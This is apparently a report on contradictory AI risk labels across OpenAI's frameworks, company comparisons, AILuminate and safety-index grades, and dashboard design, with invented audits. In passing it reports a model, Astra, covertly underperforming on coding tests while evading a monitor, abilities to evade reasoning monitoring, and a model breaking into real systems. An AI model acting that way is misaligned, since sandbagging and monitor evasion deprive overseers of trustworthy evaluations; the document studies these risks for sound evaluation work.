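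OpenAI quarantined the model's weights, so a tier would have made little difference to how it handled the model. The tier matters more for GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, OpenAI blamed GPT-5.6 Sol's failure to build a complete exploit on poor judgement about which leads to pursue. When a model of similar scale then broke into real systems, OpenAI had reason to check whether its July evaluation had underestimated GPT-5.6 Sol too. The *Frontier Governance Framework* gives a serious incident as an example of what could require OpenAI to update a model's safety report.

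After the incident, OpenAI also began requiring monitoring of a model's reasoning in all training and evaluations that involve tools, for models with "GPT‑5.6 Sol capability or higher". This threshold doesn't match OpenAI's tiers. GPT-6 Luna is rated High in cybersecurity but scores well below GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may fall outside the rule. Two models in the same tier can therefore have different safeguards without contradiction. But OpenAI would need to say which tests define "GPT-5.6 Sol capability", or the rule will become unclear as those tests are replaced.

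### Two frameworks for the same models

OpenAI also applies two sets of tiers to the same models. The *Preparedness Framework* has two named tiers, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* has three numbered ones. OpenAI announced in May that the *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control.

| Risk | *Preparedness Framework* | *Frontier Governance Framework* |
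|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | High, Critical | Tiers 2 and 3 match High and Critical |
| Cybersecurity | High, Critical | Tiers 2 and 3 closely match High and Critical |
| AI self-improvement | High, Critical | Part of loss of control |
| Loss of control | No tiers of its own | Tiers 1 to 3, mostly exploratory |
| Harmful manipulation | No tiers | Included, but without tiers so far |

Even the close matches have small differences. In cybersecurity, OpenAI limits Tier 2 to models that give substantial help to "small organizations", a condition that High doesn't have. The tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons describe only chemical and biological threats, so a Tier 2 label there doesn't cover nuclear weapons. OpenAI says nobody can fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting.

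Readers are most likely to misread the tiers for loss of control. Tier 2 there describes a model that is broadly equal to a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection, including monitoring of its reasoning. It is not the same as High in AI self-improvement.

For example, OpenAI rates Astra below High in AI self-improvement, but it found some Tier 2 abilities in testing. When OpenAI repeated its test of hidden underperformance with coding tasks, the first layer of its production monitor caught only 2.1% of cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, also found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, though it didn't test whether Astra could succeed.

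Other evidence favors Tier 1. Monitors that saw both Astra's reasoning and its actions caught every attack in a test with planted targets. Much of the evasion occurred only when testers asked for it, which fits Tier 1's description of deception in "narrow, highly prompted scenarios". Astra's tier for loss of control is therefore debatable. But if OpenAI placed it in Tier 2, that wouldn't contradict "below High" in AI self-improvement, though the same two labels would contradict each other in biology.

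The loss-of-control tiers also have a gap. Tier 1 covers only models whose abilities don't approach those of human experts, while Tier 2 requires both expert-level ability and reliable evasion of monitors. A model that has expert-level ability but can't reliably evade monitors fits neither tier.

Keeping the definitions consistent across two documents will become harder as OpenAI revises them. OpenAI dropped the phrase "tool-augmented" from the Critical definition for Astra, but the phrase is still in Tier 3. Each further change to the *Preparedness Framework* could leave more outdated wording in the newer document. It would be safer to keep each definition in one document and have the other refer to it by version.

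### Comparing cyber labels across companies

OpenAI can at least try to make its own documents consistent. Companies have no shared scale, and the differences between them are especially large in cybersecurity.

| Company | Possible labels for cyber ability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Below High, High, Critical | Astra is Critical; GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are treated as High |
| Google | Alert threshold reached or not; Critical Capability Level reached or not | In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold but not the Critical level |
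| Anthropic | No cyber threshold in the current policy's table | No cyber tier for Claude models under that table |

The word "Critical" is misleading because Google and OpenAI use it for different thresholds. Google sets its Critical levels at the minimum abilities needed for severe harm, whether or not the route to that harm is new, so they are closer in purpose to OpenAI's High. A model could reach Google's Critical level without meeting OpenAI's definition of Critical, but the reverse is very unlikely.

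Google has no Tracked level for cybersecurity to use as a lower tier. Its alert threshold isn't a substitute for High, because reaching it leads first to a closer look, while being "treated as High" leads directly to safeguards.

Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so a customer who ranked models by their published cyber tiers would have no place for its Mythos model and might wrongly put it at the bottom. Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the GPT-5.6 system card that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates High, still fell short of Mythos overall.

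Shared tests are a better basis for comparison. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 had completed it in 2 of 10. The institute judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security, once given access and told to attack. If testers give other companies' models the same tools, time and access, they can check whether that description fits those models too, whatever tiers the developers have assigned.

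## Showing grades, colours and pass marks on evaluation dashboards

Most readers who compare models see the results on a dashboard, which reduces each result to a grade, a colour or a pass mark. These labels can contradict one another even when all the underlying scores are correct.

### Four faults that need no bad data

Suppose Larch's developer keeps its cut-off of 65 but moves to a longer test of 500 exercises, and its dashboard shows whole percentages.

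| Exact score | Shown as | Compared before rounding | Compared after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64.4% | 64% | under | under |
| 64.6% | 65% | under | over |
| 65.2% | 65% | over | over |

Suppose the cut-off is 65% and a model scores 323 out of 500, or 64.6%. A dashboard that rounds the score before comparing it shows that the model has reached the cut-off, while an assessment report that uses the exact count puts it just under. Rounding twice can raise even lower scores to the cut-off, because 64.46% becomes 64.5% and then 65%. The program should compare the exact score and round only what it displays. When a score is this close, the display also needs an extra decimal place, or readers will see "65%, under the cut-off of 65%".

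Showing an average beside a worst case causes a different conflict. The worst case here is the highest score, because higher scores mean more danger.

| Larch's target | Score | Against a cut-off of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | 40 | under |
| Company networks | 55 | under |
| Operating systems | 85 | over |
| Average | 60 | under |
| Worst case | 85 | over |

If the summary page colours Larch by its average result and the detail page by its worst, Larch appears green on the first and red on the second. Both calculations are correct, and the colours contradict each other only if both pages label the result "cyber capability". The developer should therefore either use one rule on both pages or give the two results different names.

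Many dashboards also store a label separately from the score, so if someone corrects the score, the label stays as it was.

| Date | Stored score | Stored label | Label the score should have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | 62 | under | under |
| 9 May, after a scoring bug is fixed | 68 | under | over |

Thresholds can also become inconsistent when each page has its own copy. Larch's original dashboard and test sheet could have ended up with different cut-offs if the developer lowered the cut-off from 65 to 60 only on the dashboard.

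| View | Cut-off in use | Larch's score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | 60 | 62 | over |
| Test sheet | 65 | 62 | under |

### AILuminate's grades

AILuminate, a public benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests how often a chatbot gives harmful answers, so its grades describe behaviour and not dangerous capability. MLCommons gives each system prompts in 12 hazard categories, and a group of AI evaluators decides which responses break its guidelines. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the grade depends on how the system compares with a reference built from the two safest small open models.

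| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times |
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of responses, whatever the reference |

Version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark covers 15 systems from 2024. None is graded Excellent, four are Very Good (including two Claude models), eight are Good, two are Fair and one is Poor. Mistral Large is Fair through its ordinary interface and Good with output moderation switched on. These two grades are consistent because MLCommons grades whole systems, and the moderation filter is part of the system.

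MLCommons gives each system an overall grade and a grade for each hazard, and these can differ widely. Suppose each hazard has 1,000 prompts and the overall grade pools all the responses.

| Hazard | Reference violations | System's violations | Ratio | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate weapons | 10 | 35 | 3.5 | Poor |
| Each of the other eleven | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | Very Good |
| All twelve | 120 | 57 | 0.475 | Very Good |

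This invented system is graded Very Good overall and Poor on weapons. Both grades are correct, but a buyer who saw only the overall grade would miss the hazard that matters most here.

The Excellent grade can cause a stranger result because it is the only grade with a fixed limit. Suppose two hazards have 10,000 prompts each and the reference system is already very safe.

| Hazard | Reference violations | System's violations | Ratio | Grade |
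|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 2 | 9 | 4.5 | Excellent, at 0.09% |
| Defamation | 10 | 14 | 1.4 | Good |
| Both | 12 | 23 | 1.9 | Fair, at 0.115% |

The parts are graded Excellent and Good, but the overall grade is Fair. The privacy result also meets the condition for Poor, so the scale needs a rule for which grade applies. This case arises only with a much lower violation rate than most chatbots achieved in 2024, but it becomes more likely as the reference improves. If every grade were based on a ratio to the reference, pooling could never produce an overall grade outside the range of the parts.

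The grades are also imprecise. *AILuminate* (2025), the paper describing the benchmark, warns that a result's error band can span several grades. The bands are wider for less safe systems, because the evaluators are much more likely to mark a safe response as unsafe than the reverse. MLCommons mentions "substantial uncertainty" on its results page, but the overview gives each system a single grade, so readers can't tell from it which systems are near a boundary.

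A grade for ordinary use also does not apply to deliberate attacks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models received Very Good or Good on AILuminate in normal use, and that all the models tested did worse against jailbreak prompts. A dashboard with a single "AILuminate" column would have to state whether it shows grades for normal use or for jailbreak prompts.

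### A C that is also a C+

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of models. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, gave seven experts evidence on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six domains. The experts graded the domains they knew, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

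Its scale gives C+ a value of 2.3, C a value of 2.0 and D− a value of 0.7. All the overall grades in the summary table fit the rule that a company gets the highest letter whose value its score has reached. The winter scores and grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) also fit this rule.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change in score | Change in grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
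| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 | none |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 | down |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 | none |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) | −0.11 | none |

OpenAI gets a downward arrow for losing 0.03 points, while Alibaba Cloud loses almost four times as much and gets none. The arrow correctly shows that OpenAI's letter grade fell, but it is poor evidence that OpenAI's practices got worse, because the institute also added two indicators and a new reviewer between editions, and either change could move a score by 0.03.

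The summer report is also inconsistent. OpenAI has a C in the table but "C+, 2.28" in the paragraph above it. It is more likely that someone left the winter letter in the text when the score changed than that 2.28 was rounded to 2.3 before the cut-off was applied. Rounding would produce the C+, but it would also turn Anthropic's 2.66 into 2.7, which is a B−, and the paragraph gives Anthropic a C+.

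The Future of Life Institute prints a different scale on the index's web page, with whole letters only (A is 4, B is 3, C is 2, D is 1 and F is 0). It also reports there that three companies failed, which is true on the report's scale. If a company must reach a letter's value to earn it, five companies fail on the web scale, because Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87) also fall below a D. If each score is rounded to the nearest letter instead, xAI's 0.65 becomes a D and only two companies fail. Neither method gives three, so the page probably shows an old legend beside new grades.

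The overall letters also hide a wide spread of domain grades. Anthropic's C+ combines a B+ for information sharing with a D+ for existential safety, the domain about plans for controlling far more capable AI. The institute prints the domain grades under the overall one, so readers can see the spread, but they can't recompute the overall score from the letters. OpenAI's six domain letters average 2.10 and its overall score is 2.28, because converting a domain score to a letter drops the part above that letter's cut-off.

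### Two gradings of the same frameworks

One of the index's six domains covers companies' safety frameworks. SaferAI, another nonprofit, has also graded these frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They weighted the criteria within four dimensions and gave each dimension a quarter of the total. Five companies with published frameworks appear in both gradings.

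| Company | SaferAI, overall | Safety index, frameworks only, winter 2025 | Safety index, frameworks only, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

The 34% and the B− are based on different standards, so they can't be compared like school grades, where 34% would usually be a clear fail and B− a respectable pass. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and call them aspirational. They calculate that a company that matched the best practice found among the 12 on every criterion would still score only 54%. Their percentages can't be converted into the index's letters, so the two levels neither agree nor disagree.

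SaferAI's ranking of the five companies nearly matches the summer index's. The two differ on only one of the ten possible pairs of companies, Meta and Google.

Stelling and colleagues explain that their order differs from other assessments because they count only explicit commitments in the frameworks, while others include research and reports on individual models. That accounts for some of the gap with the index's overall scores, where Google leads Meta by 2.01 to 1.32. It can't account for the reversal within the frameworks domain, because there the institute used SaferAI's own indicators and evidence, and its reviewers did only the scoring.

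Different editions of the frameworks don't explain it either. An evidence sheet from the Future of Life Institute lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the version SaferAI scored, alongside the other companies' 2025 frameworks. When the reviewers graded that generation of documents in winter, they put Google further ahead of Meta than they had in summer.

What remains is judgement and weighting. SaferAI's scores for the two companies show how little it takes to change their order.

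| Dimension | Weight | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 25% | 23% | 22% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 25% | 27% | 21% |
| Treating risks | 25% | 20% | 27% |
| Governance | 25% | 15% | 12% |
| Total | 100% | 21% | 20% |

Before rounding, Meta leads by about three-quarters of a point. If risk treatment counted for a third of the total and the other dimensions shared the rest equally, Google would be just ahead. Stelling and colleagues also deduct points for discretionary phrases such as "may consider", which they found more often in Google's framework, and they credit a commitment without judging its quality. The institute's reviewers could judge quality, and one praised Meta's threat modelling but found its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate. The only reversal is therefore real, but the gap is too small to support a claim that either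 framework is better.

SaferAI's paper gives two different figures for the best-practice ceiling, 51% in its summary and 54% in its results section. The difference comes entirely from the ceiling for risk analysis, which is 28% in the summary and 39% in the results section. Each total is the correct average of the four figures beside it, so checking the arithmetic in either section alone wouldn't reveal the discrepancy.

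### When four scores describe one flaw

Software security has a much longer history of competing labels for the same flaw. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compares four vulnerability scoring systems on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024.

| System | What it estimates | Output |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | How severe the flaw is | 0 to 10 |
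| EPSS | How likely attackers are to exploit it in the next 30 days | 0% to 100% |
| Exploitability Index | How likely exploitation is, from the flaw's description and the product's history | 0 to 10 |
| SSVC | What the organisation should do | Four actions, from "Track" to "Act" |

When the scores were sorted into bands, different systems showed almost no agreement beyond chance. On the 458 flaws that had all four scores, Cohen's kappa between different systems ranged from −0.01 to 0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

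That figure exaggerates the conflict. CVSS scores many flaws above 7 out of 10, while EPSS gives nearly all of them a probability close to zero. Two such systems could rank every flaw in the same order and still never put a flaw in the same band. Comparing rankings is fairer, and CVSS rankings had a weak to moderate correlation with those of both EPSS and the Exploitability Index.

The lists of top priorities still had little in common, with only five flaws in the top 100 of all four systems. Ties made some lists much longer than 100. The "top 20" contained 198 flaws in CVSS and 279 in one version of SSVC. With lists that long, chance alone would put two or three flaws on all four lists.

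Koscinski and colleagues conclude that the systems lack a shared idea of risk because they measure different things. Of the 13 flaws that attackers were known to have exploited, CVSS scored 12 at 7 or more, while EPSS gave nine less than a 10% chance of being exploited. A flaw can be both severe and unlikely to be exploited this month. The two ratings contradict each other only when a dashboard translates both into "priority" and shows high in one column and low in the next. Koscinski and colleagues advise against averaging the scores, because this can amplify noise, and recommend interpreting them in light of what each organisation needs to protect.

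On an AI dashboard, a capability tier, a refusal rate and a residual-risk rating each need a separate heading that states the question it answers, and they should not share a colour scale.

### When one judge gives two answers

Two results can reasonably conflict if they answer different questions, but not if the same judge answered the same question twice. Many AI tests use a language model to grade responses, either by scoring each one or by choosing the better of two. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) asked models to do both on about 10,800 pairs of responses and counted how often the scores and choices disagreed.

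| Judge | Conflicts with scores from 1 to 5 | Conflicts with finer scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% |

Some of these conflicts are not contradictions. Wang and colleagues count a conflict if two responses both get 4 and the judge prefers one of them. If a 4 covers a range of quality, as a risk band covers a range of risks, the equal scores and the preference can both be right. To test how much the coarse scale contributes, they had the judge score out of 100 and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. This removed about a third of the conflicts for Llama and a fifth for GPT-4o, so most of the conflicts have another cause. Both judges are models from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

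A judge's choices can also contradict each other. Llama was inconsistent on 15% of sets of five responses and GPT-4o on 24%, for example by choosing A over B and B over C but not A over C. Most inconsistencies were milder, with A tied with B and B tied with C but A chosen over C. If a tie means "too close to call", many small differences should produce this pattern. Combining the judge's probabilities from both orders of presentation cut the rates to 4% for Llama and 6% for GPT-4o.

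If a dashboard ranks models by head-to-head wins and prints average scores beside the ranking, the two can conflict. Model A can rank first with an average of 4.0 while model B ranks second with 4.2. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) proposes a measure that is useful to publish with such a ranking. It is the smallest number of the judge's choices that would have to change for all of them to fit one order. For a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the number is 1.

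### One record behind every page

Most of the faults above come from copying a label or threshold that the page should have calculated or looked up. The fix is to store each result once, with everything needed to work out its label. A record for Larch's original test might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and configuration | Larch 1.0, with tools, safeguards off |
| Result | 62 of 100 exercises solved |
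| Test | Version 3, run on 1 May |
| Cut-off | 65%, version 2, in force since 1 March |
| Rule | Over if the whole 95% interval is above the cut-off, under if it is all below, otherwise undecided |
| Interval, calculated | 52% to 71% |
| Label, calculated | Undecided |

Every page, chart and sentence that mentions the label should take it from this record, so that nobody has to type "under" into a table or "C+" into a paragraph. The program works from the count of 62, so rounding affects only the display. If the developer also publishes an average or a worst case, each should have its own rule and name in the record.

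A program can't calculate a verdict that rests on expert judgement. The developer should store it with its date, the people responsible and the results they relied on. If one of those results changes, the dashboard should mark the verdict as due for review and leave the decision to the reviewers.

Cut-offs need version numbers because a change of scale can go unnoticed when the name stays the same. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) compares two versions of CVSS on 113 vulnerabilities. The average exploitability score was 8.26 in version 2 and 2.89 in version 3. Most of that drop comes from the scale, since the highest score in the sample fell from 10 to 3.9. A dashboard that kept its red threshold at 5 after the switch would no longer mark any exploitability score as red.

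*AILuminate* sets stricter rules than most for publishing grades. Publishers must state the benchmark's version and declare results from retired versions "obsolete". If the system on sale differs from the one MLCommons tested in its weights, system prompt or safety features, they must present it as untested. Designers of safety dashboards could adopt both rules, as long as they keep old evidence of dangerous capabilities visible.

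The uncertainty belongs beside the label, in the same type size. Larch's interval contains the cut-off, so green or red would be inaccurate, and the dashboard needs a third colour for "undecided". When a grade's error band crosses the boundary between "Fair" and "Good", "Fair to Good" is a better label than either word alone. This makes a dashboard less tidy, and some companies will dislike losing a clean "Good". But a reader who sees "Fair to Good" one month and "Good" the next can tell that the system may not have changed.

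## Finding contradictions and deciding which tier governs

Storing each result once keeps every copy of a label the same, but it also spreads a bad rule or a wrong verdict to every page. An audit therefore has to check the rules and the evidence as well as the labels. The audit has six steps.

1. List every label the developer has published, including those in blog posts and release notices, with its date and the model version.
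2. Trace each label to its results and its rule, and work the label out again.
3. Write down the combinations that the framework forbids, and look for them in the list.
4. Raise one score at a time, leave the others alone, and confirm that no tier falls.
5. Recompute the labels with each defensible version of the data, for example with refusals counted as failures and then as successes.
6. Record every label that flips, and what flipped it.

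An outsider with only the published labels can do the first and third steps. The other steps require the scores and scoring rules, which companies often don't publish. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) explores one way around this, which is to have an independent party check whether a company follows its own framework.

### Auditing an invented assessment

Rowan 1 and Rowan 2 are invented models from the same developer, whose framework has four rules.

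- A model reaches a tier in a domain if it reaches the tier's cut-off on more than half of the tests that count. The cut-off is 60% for High and 80% for Critical.
- A test doesn't count if the model scores over 90% on it, because the developer considers it saturated.
- Every Critical model is also High.
- A High model needs safeguards against misuse before release.

The developer's nine published labels contain one contradiction of each of the five kinds.

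| Label | Published in | Model and domain | Text | Raw scores on three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report | Rowan 1, cybersecurity | High | 88, 64, 40 |
| 2 | Report | Rowan 2, cybersecurity | Below High | 93, 66, 45 |
| 3 | Report | Rowan 1, biology | Below High | 50, 62, 58 |
| 4 | Dashboard | Rowan 1, biology | High | 50, 62, 58 |
| 5 | Report | Rowan 2, biology | Critical reached | 84, 82, 70 |
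| 6 | Report | Rowan 2, biology | High not reached | 84, 82, 70 |
| 7 | Report | Rowan 1, AI research | Below High | 35, 41, 22 |
| 8 | Report | Rowan 2, AI research | Below High | 72, 65, 30 |
| 9 | Release notice | Rowan 1 | Released, misuse safeguards to follow | |

The auditor's findings are as follows.

| Step | Labels | Finding | Kind of contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 4 | One model has two tiers in the same domain | Between documents |
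| 2 | 8 | Two of three scores are over 60, so the rule gives High | Between tests and tier |
| 3 | 5 and 6 | Critical without High | Between tiers in one domain |
| 3 | 1 and 9 | High and released without safeguards | Between tier and safeguards |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | Rowan 2 does better on every test and gets a lower tier | Between models |
| 5 | 3 | Flips to High if refusals count as successes | None, but it explains labels 3 and 4 |

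Labels 6 and 8 are mistakes that the developer can correct by redoing the sums. Relabelling can't fix the conflict between labels 1 and 9, so the developer has to add the safeguards or withdraw Rowan 1.

Label 2 is harder to catch because the developer followed its own rules. Rowan 2 scored 93 on the first test, so the developer excluded that test. This left one success in two tests, which isn't more than half. Raising Rowan 1's 88 to 91 would lower its tier in the same way, so the auditor could have found the fault before Rowan 2 existed.

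The rule is also worth testing on scores that no model has achieved yet. Each score falls into one of four bands (under 60, 60 to 79, 80 to 90, and over 90), so three tests give 64 combinations and 144 ways to move one score up one band. The tier falls in 18 of those moves. In another three, the model ends up with over 90% on every test, which leaves no tests that count and therefore no tier. If none of the 144 moves lowers the tier, raising several scores together can't lower it either, because any such rise is a series of single moves. Counting a saturated test as a success fixes the rule and puts Rowan 2 in the High tier.

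Labels 3 and 4 differ because the dashboard counts refusals as successes, which raises the third biology score from 58 to 63. Both methods are defensible, so the auditor can't use arithmetic to decide which tier is right. The auditor should choose the versions of the data for step 5 before seeing any results. Otherwise, the list may include only versions that leave the labels unchanged.

Label 7 passes every step and could still be false, if the testers failed to bring out what Rowan 1 can do.

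### Checking forecasters before the answers are known

Such checks can show that two forecasts about 2035 can't both be right, even though neither can be marked yet. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested forecasts from two OpenAI models of the time on four relations. It scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called scores over 0.2 strong. For negation, the score is how far the probabilities that an event will and won't happen are from adding up to 1.

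| Relation | What a consistent forecaster does | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Gives an event and its opposite chances that add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Gives the same answer to a reworded question | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Never lowers a running total, such as climbers of Everest, in later years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
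| Bayes' rule | Makes P(A given B) × P(B) equal P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

They also ran a version of step 4. They asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made the criminal records better or worse. In 78 cases the model first denied bail, then changed its decision when the record got worse.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the list to ten relations, including "and", "or" and conditional probabilities. Its main score treats the forecasts as betting prices and measures the profit that a trader could guarantee. If a forecaster gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the profit is −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)). This is about 0.01 for 50% and 60%, which is the paper's limit for passing, and about 0.057 for 89% and 1%, although both pairs have sums ten points away from 100%.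 The formula penalizes errors near 0% or 100% more heavily, which suits forecasts of rare catastrophes.

They compared these scores with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). More consistent forecasters were also more accurate, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.85 depending on the questions and the scoring method. The check on conditional probabilities had the strongest correlation with accuracy, at 0.69 to 0.92. The negation check was unreliable because its correlation was positive on one set of questions and negative on the other. The sample of forecasters was small, and part of the correlation exists because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

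Later studies mostly confirm that more consistent models tend to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about stock returns and found a rank correlation of 0.91 between consistency and accuracy, although some of the models may have seen the returns in training. Simple consistency checks are becoming less useful, since *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models it tested do very well on two of them. Harder checks still work. Andrews and Sarkar found more inconsistency when they added questions linking several days or stocks, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold.

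An auditor cares more about whether inconsistency points to the particular answers that are wrong. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven recent models for a probability directly, then for the components needed to calculate it. Within each model, larger gaps between the direct and calculated probabilities went with larger errors, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

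The strongest counter-evidence comes from *Probability Contracts* (Chen and Li, 2026), which tested systems on 1,000 small artificial worlds where the exact probabilities could be calculated. The system with the smallest overall error was much worse at negation than its closest rival. When a system was asked for the same probability in two ways, the disagreement between its answers accounted for only 11% to 52% of the average error, depending on the system. Both answers shared the rest of the error, so comparing them could not reveal it.

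### Which tier applies in the meantime

When two labels conflict and neither is clearly a mistake, the developer has four common ways to decide which safeguards to apply.

| Rule | Delay | False alarms | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest tier governs | None in applying safeguards, though release may have to wait for them | Many | Run fewer tests and publish fewer labels |
| Hold the release and re-test | Days to months | Few, if the new test is better | Repeat the test until the result is convenient |
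| A named person decides, with written reasons | Usually short | Depends on the person | Put pressure on that person |
| Amend the rule for future models only | None | Unchanged for the current model | Leave rules vague and fix them after release |

Letting the highest tier govern is the safest rule while nobody knows which label is right. But as labels are added, the rule becomes more likely to set the tier too high, because a new label can raise the tier but never lower it. This also gives people a reason to skip tests, which the developer can limit by fixing the list of required tests in advance.

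Re-testing helps only if chance caused the conflict or the new test removes a known flaw. Potash found that GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were equally inconsistent on average. Most of GLM's inconsistency varied with the wording of the question, so averaging repeated answers would reduce it. A much larger share of Gemini's persisted under every wording, and asking again wouldn't remove that share.

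Re-testing is also easy to abuse. Suppose a test flags a dangerous model 80% of the time, and has just done so. A developer that re-tests up to three times and stops at the first clean result will clear the model 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³).

The US FDA's guidance for drug makers, *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), deals well with the same temptation. A manufacturer has to investigate every result outside the limits and keep a written record. It shouldn't blame the laboratory unless the investigation clearly shows an error there. It has to complete the investigation even if it rejects the batch, because the same cause may have affected other batches. An AI developer could adopt all of these practices, and should also set the number of repeat tests in advance and count every result.

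A named person can decide without waiting for a re-test or following a formula, but may work for the company that wants to release the model. Written reasons help only if outsiders know what the decision should depend on. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises OpenAI for not detailing the criteria its Safety Advisory Group uses. The written decision should include the rejected label and the evidence that would reverse the choice.

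If amendments to the rule apply only to future models, a developer can't clear its current model by rewriting the rule. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, this would have prevented OpenAI from relying on a clarification it published with the model. But a rule known to be faulty would still apply to current models, so Rowan 2 would remain "Below High" in cybersecurity. An amendment that raises a model's tier should therefore apply immediately, and one that lowers it should wait for the next model.

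These rules work better in sequence than as alternatives. The highest tier governs from the day someone finds the conflict. The developer then investigates by a fixed date, and a named person closes the case in writing. If the date passes without a decision, the highest tier stays in force. For Rowan 1 in biology, this means applying High safeguards now and re-testing on a version that rarely refuses.

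### The case against forcing agreement

The easiest way to pass a consistency audit is to label every model "Below High", write rules that produce that label, and never run hard tests, because the labels would then agree perfectly. Similarly, Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several of their checks, including negation and paraphrase.

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig point out in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* that someone who is 99% sure that HIV doesn't cause AIDS, and gives a 1% chance that it does, is consistent. A similar belief within South Africa's government delayed treatment and led to an estimated 330,000 deaths. Someone who gives a 99.9% chance that HIV causes AIDS and a 1% chance that it doesn't is inconsistent, because the total is 100.9%, but would have started treatment. Arkes and colleagues also searched the research literature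 for people who had repeatedly lost money through inconsistent preferences, and found no demonstrated case among 107 articles. In a study of men's beliefs about a screening test for prostate cancer, Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) found no evidence that inconsistent beliefs led to economic loss.

Safety tiers differ from everyday choices because a developer may get no second chance after a catastrophe, whereas a person who loses a bet can learn from it. Outsiders also have little besides the tier labels to go on. Even so, making the tiers consistent does not replace the need for evidence.

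Forcing agreement can also destroy useful evidence. In Potash's study, a model's direct answers were 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth when they differed greatly from its own calculation as when the two nearly matched. If a developer averages two conflicting labels and deletes the originals, nobody can use the disagreement as a warning of possible error.

Attempts to improve forecasts by making them consistent have had mixed results. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers until a trader could no longer profit from them. It became more consistent on the relations they had adjusted for, but neither its consistency on other relations nor its accuracy reliably improved. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) reports that training a model to be consistent raised its score on factual questions from 83.2% to 84.8%, but that correcting its answers afterwards brought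 no reliable gain. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) instead trained a model on the outcomes of forecasts. The profit a trader could guarantee from the model's inconsistencies fell by 15%, but its negation errors got worse.

### What a consistent set guarantees

A mathematical reply to the critics comes from *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007), which proves that if a set of probabilities breaks the laws of probability, some consistent set gets a better score however the facts turn out.

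Suppose assessors give a model a 50% chance of being Critical and a 40% chance of being High. These estimates break the nesting rule. The table shows the total squared error (lower is better) for their estimates and for two consistent replacements.

| The truth about the model | Critical 50%, High 40% | Critical 45%, High 45% | Critical 44%, High 46% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 0.6100 | 0.6050 | 0.6052 |
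| High but not Critical | 0.6100 | 0.5050 | 0.4852 |
| Below High | 0.4100 | 0.4050 | 0.4052 |

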